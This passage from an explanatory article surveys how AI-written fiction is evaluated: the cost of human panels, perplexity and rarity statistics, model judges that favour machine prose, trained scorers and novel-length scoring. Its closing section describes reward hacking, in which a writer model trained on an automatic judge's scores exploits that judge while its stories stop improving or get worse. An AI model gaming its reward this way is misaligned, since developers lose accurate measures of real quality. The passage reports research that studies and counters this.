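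The most common way to save money is to judge excerpts. The $22,500 budget for 1,000 pairs, each including a human-written text, is about an eighteenth of the cost of reading 1,000 books. But excerpts leave out most of the evidence about plot, character development and structure.

Sampling passages from longer works reduces the cost of judging them. If three judges each read five 500-word passages from each of the 1,000 books, the work would take about 520 hours in total and cost around $21,000, a twentieth of the price of full reading. The judges would miss nearly all contradictions between distant chapters, though, so sampling is little use for studying consistency.

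The cost of judging falls in proportion to the number of judges, so using one expert per pair instead of three cuts it from $22,500 to $7,500. But with only one expert, the researcher can't measure whether experts agree. Small panels have long been common. A survey cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* found that 39% of papers used between one and five evaluators. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers that used Mechanical Turk and found that 14 didn't report how many people had judged each text.

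If a researcher only wants each model's average result, a fixed number of judgements is more informative when spread over more prompts, because three opinions on one story are all affected by that story's peculiarities. The $22,500 would pay for one expert on each of 3,000 pairs, drawn from 300 prompts. But unless suitable human writing already exists, 300 prompts also need 300 new human excerpts at $75 each, which raises the cost of excerpts from $7,500 to $22,500.

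Replacing experts with general readers saves less than the hourly rates suggest, because a study needs about 20 general readers to get a verdict roughly as repeatable as that of three experts. At Li and colleagues' rate of 38 cents a story, 20 people judging a pair of stories cost about $15, against $22.50 for the three experts. The $15 figure is probably low, since Li and colleagues' raters read shorter texts and wrote fewer explanations. The choice should also depend on whose opinion the study is meant to measure.

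Researchers can also use judgements that the public has already made. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* used readers' existing ratings of 600 new books. Paying three people to read them all would have cost around $450,000. However, the researchers could not control who read which book or whether readers knew the author. A newly generated novel has no ratings until somebody publishes it and enough people finish it. A newspaper quiz like the one in the *New York Times* can collect votes faster, but only on short passages.

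## Can an automatic judge stand in for human readers?

Paying people to read is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a program judge the writing instead. They use three kinds of program. Text statistics measure features of the words, such as how rare the phrases are. Model judges are language models that researchers ask to score or compare texts. Trained scorers are models that researchers have trained further on people's verdicts or edits. Researchers test a program by running it on texts that people have already judged and measuring how often it agrees with them. People also disagree with one another, so the fair comparison is with how often two people agree.

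### Measuring unusual words

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A program records the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it, then calculates:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of word i. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Some researchers treat high perplexity as a sign of surprise. The Creativity Index is based on how much of a text already appears on the web. A program finds the share of the text's words that aren't part of any phrase of at least 5 words found on the web, repeats this for each minimum length up to 12 words, and adds up the shares.

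Tutone and colleagues compared seven such statistics with readers' ratings of 200 short stories. The Creativity Index correlated at only 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with how effective readers found a story, so readers tended to find predictable stories slightly more effective. The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and how detailed readers found a story.

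In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether rare phrases are creative. Twenty-six professional writers read passages from *The New Yorker* and passages by models. They judged whether each selected phrase made sense alone, fitted the passage and was novel, and the researchers called a phrase creative if it passed all three tests. Only about 9% of the phrases in the top quarter for rarity were creative, which is little better than average, since the writers found 7% of all phrases novel.

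A statistic that rewards rare phrases can miss creative writing and reward a model's mistakes. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" is made of common word sequences, but a writer judged it creative because of what it foreshadows. GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is very rare, and a writer thought it didn't fit its passage. In human prose, rarer phrases fitted their context as well as common ones, but in prose by the two open models they fitted less well.

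### Asking a model to score stories

For their main experiment, Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and had five models write 20 stories each from other prompts on the forum. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them.

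The model judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The researchers gave it one story and the definition of one quality at a time, and it returned a score, a short reason and a quotation from the story. They had first asked for all 11 scores at once, but a high score for one quality seemed to raise the others. They ran every request three times.

| Quality | Readers: forum stories | Readers: model stories | Model judge: forum stories | Model judge: model stories |
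| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
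| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the two sets of stories about equally. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. Both favored the models, but neither would quite remain significant after a strict correction for testing 11 qualities. The model judge scored the models' stories significantly higher on all 11.

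Llama gave every model story full marks on six qualities, so on those it couldn't tell the best stories from the worst or rank GPT-5.2 against Mistral, which is what researchers usually want from a judge. On overall creativity, its preference for the model stories was no larger than the readers' (0.10 points against 0.11), but only because it gave the forum stories 4.90, which left almost no room for a higher score.

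Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the five writers was a Llama model, so the judge seems to favor machine prose in general rather than its own in particular. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the researchers had used Gemini to translate the forum stories into Italian. Anyone who read the translations was rating a model's wording of a person's story, which may have made the human and machine stories seem more alike than they were.

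The judge was not much better at ranking the forum stories. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the judge and the readers put a pair of stories in the same order. Tau was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which means the same order in about 66% of pairs, ignoring ties. It was 0.23 for overall creativity, or about 62% of pairs, and 0.01 for surprise, which is no better than chance.

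Some of the mismatch probably comes from the readers, because each story had only about 2.2 ratings. If these readers were as inconsistent as the students who scored short Persian texts, their average ratings would have a reliability of 0.23 to 0.36 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfect judge's correlation with such averages can't exceed the square root of their reliability, which is about 0.5 to 0.6, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 as a Kendall correlation. The results for elaboration and creativity may therefore be closer to the limit than they look. The result for surprise is harder to explain this way, unless the readers' scores for surprise were almost entirely noise.

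*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference. A model judge gave 150 plots by people an average score of 2.69 out of 5, compared with 2.02 for 150 plots by models. The plots included film synopses, which are mostly professional work, while the forum stories were by amateurs. Lu and colleagues also reported results from the best of several prompts, which makes the judge look better. When they asked the same judge about the same text three times, it gave consistent verdicts in only 40% of cases.

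### Have model judges improved?

In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues had models apply the fourteen yes/no creativity tests from *Art or Artifice?* to the same stories the experts had read. No model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) included those stories in a larger benchmark and asked models only which of two stories was better written. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 56% of pairs, and OpenAI's o3, a later model that reasons before answering, agreed on 85%. This is an improvement on the 2023 result, but the question was easier, and a model may have recognized some of the *New Yorker* stories.

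Automatic judges do much worse on other texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 model judges on pairs of texts in genres including fiction, poetry and scripts. On average, the judges matched people's preferences 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best judge reached 68.7% in English.

The reasons model judges give can also mislead. In one test, *What is Good?* (2026) found that a model praised a text's vocabulary when explaining its verdict, but simplifying the vocabulary did not change its judgement. Small models can make more basic errors. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested them on pairs that included scrambled text, and one small post-trained model chose the scrambled text 60% of the time. Post-training also made another model's choices depend more on which text came first.

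### Can models find the main flaw?

A useful judge has to notice what is most wrong with a story. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested this by damaging stories so that they knew one fault in advance. They took 326 very short stories and made three bad copies of each, by deleting a sentence, swapping two neighboring sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times. In one story, a family on vacation wants a group photograph and asks a stranger to take it. The story then reads, "They obliged." When the sentence with the request is deleted, the reader can't tell who obliged.

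Eight models then gave feedback. Three people rated each of the 1,920 comments, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.83 on whether its advice would improve the story, 0.76 on whether it would fix the biggest problem, and 0.59 on whether it would repair the deliberate damage. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79, 0.70 and 0.50. Across all eight models, feedback scored 0.58 for repairing the odd wording left by translation but under 0.4 for repairing deleted or swapped sentences.

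The prompts also let a model label a story perfect. When Gemini 1.5 Pro did so, the story was an undamaged original 52% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4. Random guesses would have been right 25% of the time, since a quarter of the stories were undamaged. These models are old and the faults were artificial, and the raters often disagreed about a story's biggest problem.

Saakyan and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to pick out the phrases that the professional writers had marked as novel, and separately those marked as not fitting the passage. They scored the results with F1, which is 100 if the model finds every marked phrase and no others. GPT-5 scored about 41 on novel phrases and about 14 on phrases that didn't fit, while random picks scored 10 and 2. The writers' marks differed, so nobody could score 100.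 Still, models are poor at finding clumsy wording, the fault that professional editors corrected most often in model-written paragraphs.

When experts compared pairs of imitations of famous authors, one by an MFA writer and one by a model, they tended to prefer the text with more phrases that GPT-5 had marked as novel. GPT-5's marks for phrases that didn't fit did not predict the experts' choices.

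### Training a scorer on professional edits

For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues reused model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited for the group's earlier study. They paired each original with its edited version, which was presumably better, and had the editor's scores for both. They trained a small model on 1,000 of these pairs to pick the better paragraph and to predict the scores.

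They then tested it on 4,729 judgements from five collections. The table shows how often each method chose the text that people had preferred.

| Texts compared | Pairs | Trained scorer | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram (AI detector) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human text and an AI counterpart | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
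| Model-written paragraphs and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Two human excerpts | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o did far worse than guessing on the first row because it chose the AI text in over 92% of pairs. In one example from the paper, a model preferred its own version of a restaurant scene to Annie Ernaux's original. The narrator in the model's version explains that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", and the model praised the passage for its emotional depth. MFA readers had rejected an Ernaux imitation for the same kind of explanation.

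The trained scorer's average is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer could get every pair in the first row right just by recognizing machine prose. The AI detector got them all right, so the human text must always have been the correct answer there. Without that row, the trained scorer averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. The trained scorer was barely better than guessing at predicting the public's votes, which is unsurprising for a model trained on professional editors' preferences.

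In a second test, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama write 100 new drafts, produced 20 edited versions of each, and let the scorer choose the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the scorer's choice and a randomly picked edit. The scorer's choices did best, with an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the drafts. Writers agreed with the scorer on 66% of pairs. Agreement was 55% when the two scores were within half a point and 80% when they were more than three points apart, so the scorer's preference is more reliable when the gap is larger. The researchers had discarded edits that the scorer rated below the draft, so the test doesn't show whether writers would agree that those edits were worse.

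The researchers also used the scorer to compare models with people, after retraining it with paragraphs by award-winning authors, all labeled 10, and published paragraphs by MFA students, all labeled 7.5. The retrained scorer gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompt was brief. This result is close to circular, because the labels came from the writers' reputations and so trained the scorer to rate literary authors above models.

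### Scoring whole novels

*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* describes the most ambitious of these systems, a scorer for complete novels called NovelCritique. The researchers compared four ways to have a model score a book:

- It reads the whole text in one go.
- It scores each chapter, and a program averages the scores.
- It revises its verdict after every chapter.
- It scores a summary of the plot and characters with a few sample passages.

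They tested these on 150 published novels, using the average rating each had received from readers on the review site Goodreads.

When GPT-4o read each book in one go, its overall scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.055 with readers' ratings, which means the two agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of books. Scoring chapter by chapter raised the correlation to 0.152, the best result for any general model. Scoring from summaries did almost as well and cost much less, since one summary can be reused for many scorings. Revising the verdict after each chapter did worse, perhaps because errors built up.

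NovelCritique is a small Llama model that the researchers trained on 176,000 reviews of 450 other books. They adjusted for harsh and generous reviewers, and for the fact that people with moderate opinions write fewer reviews. The model scored 0.277, which means it put about 64% of pairs in the right order. The training also lowered its ratings. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5. The original Llama model gave the novel 3.5 to 4.0 on three qualities, and the trained version gave it 2.5 to 3.5.

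NovelCritique also receives each book's title, genre and premise, so it may partly be predicting which kinds of book Goodreads users like. It works from a summary, which would usually leave out a contradiction between distant chapters. The researchers tested it only on published novels, so it may rank machine-written books less accurately.

### Where automatic judges match people

The best results come from the triplet study, in which a judge decides which of two stories is closer to a third. D K and Hatzel tested three automatic methods against human judges. The method that compared summaries of the stories matched the human judges 82% of the time, GPT-5 as a direct judge matched them 81% of the time, and a small trained model matched them 77% of the time. The two human judges matched each other 86% of the time.

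GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. When it chose 5, as it did for most triplets, it matched people 92.8% of the time. At 2 or 3, it was no better than guessing. Researchers could therefore keep the confident answers and send the rest to human judges. Discarding the less confident answers, as D K and Hatzel did for some comparisons, can make differences between groups look clearer than they are.

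The narrow question probably helped the automatic methods, as it did the human judges, because none of them had to decide which story was better. The automatic methods also agreed with people less often on the triplets that people found hard. When the reference was a human story and the two options were by different models, GPT-5 matched people 68% of the time and the summary method 50%.

### Training a writer to please the judge

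Developers use automatic judges to measure models, and they also train models on the judges' scores through reinforcement learning. The model writes several stories from one prompt, the judge scores each, and training makes the stories that scored above the group's average more likely.

Suppose an automatic judge gives an extra half point to any story whose narrator states the moral, and two stories in a group of eight do so. If those two score 4.5 and the others 4.0, the average is 4.125. Training then encourages the two stories with a moral and discourages the other six, although nobody has checked whether readers like morals. After enough rounds, all eight stories state the moral and score 4.5. The scores have gone up but the stories may be worse, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

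In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction, using a judge that scored its stories against a fixed list of qualities. The training score rose steadily almost to its maximum, but in comparisons by GPT-5.2, the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The model's writing became less varied, it repeated phrases more, and words in other languages appeared in a few of its stories. When the researchers trained on a single quality, such as plot coherence, the score for that quality kept rising, while overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

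As a remedy, the researchers had the judge compare the stories in each group with one another instead of scoring them separately, so there was always a winner and a loser even if every story was good. They also added a new quality every 100 steps and gave it half the weight, which changed the target before the model could exploit it. The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained model, so no human feedback was needed. With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps and kept most of its variety.

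Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the remedied model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of pairs, far more than in most studies of fiction, which suggests that the improvement was easy to see. But they never read stories by the model trained on the fixed list, so the evidence that its writing stopped improving comes entirely from GPT-5.2, another automatic judge. Automatic judges didn't always agree about the remedied model. On a list of qualities, GPT-5.2 scored it higher than the original (50.1 against 45.4 out of 100), while Claude Opus 4.5 scored it slightly lower (40.0 against 40.8).
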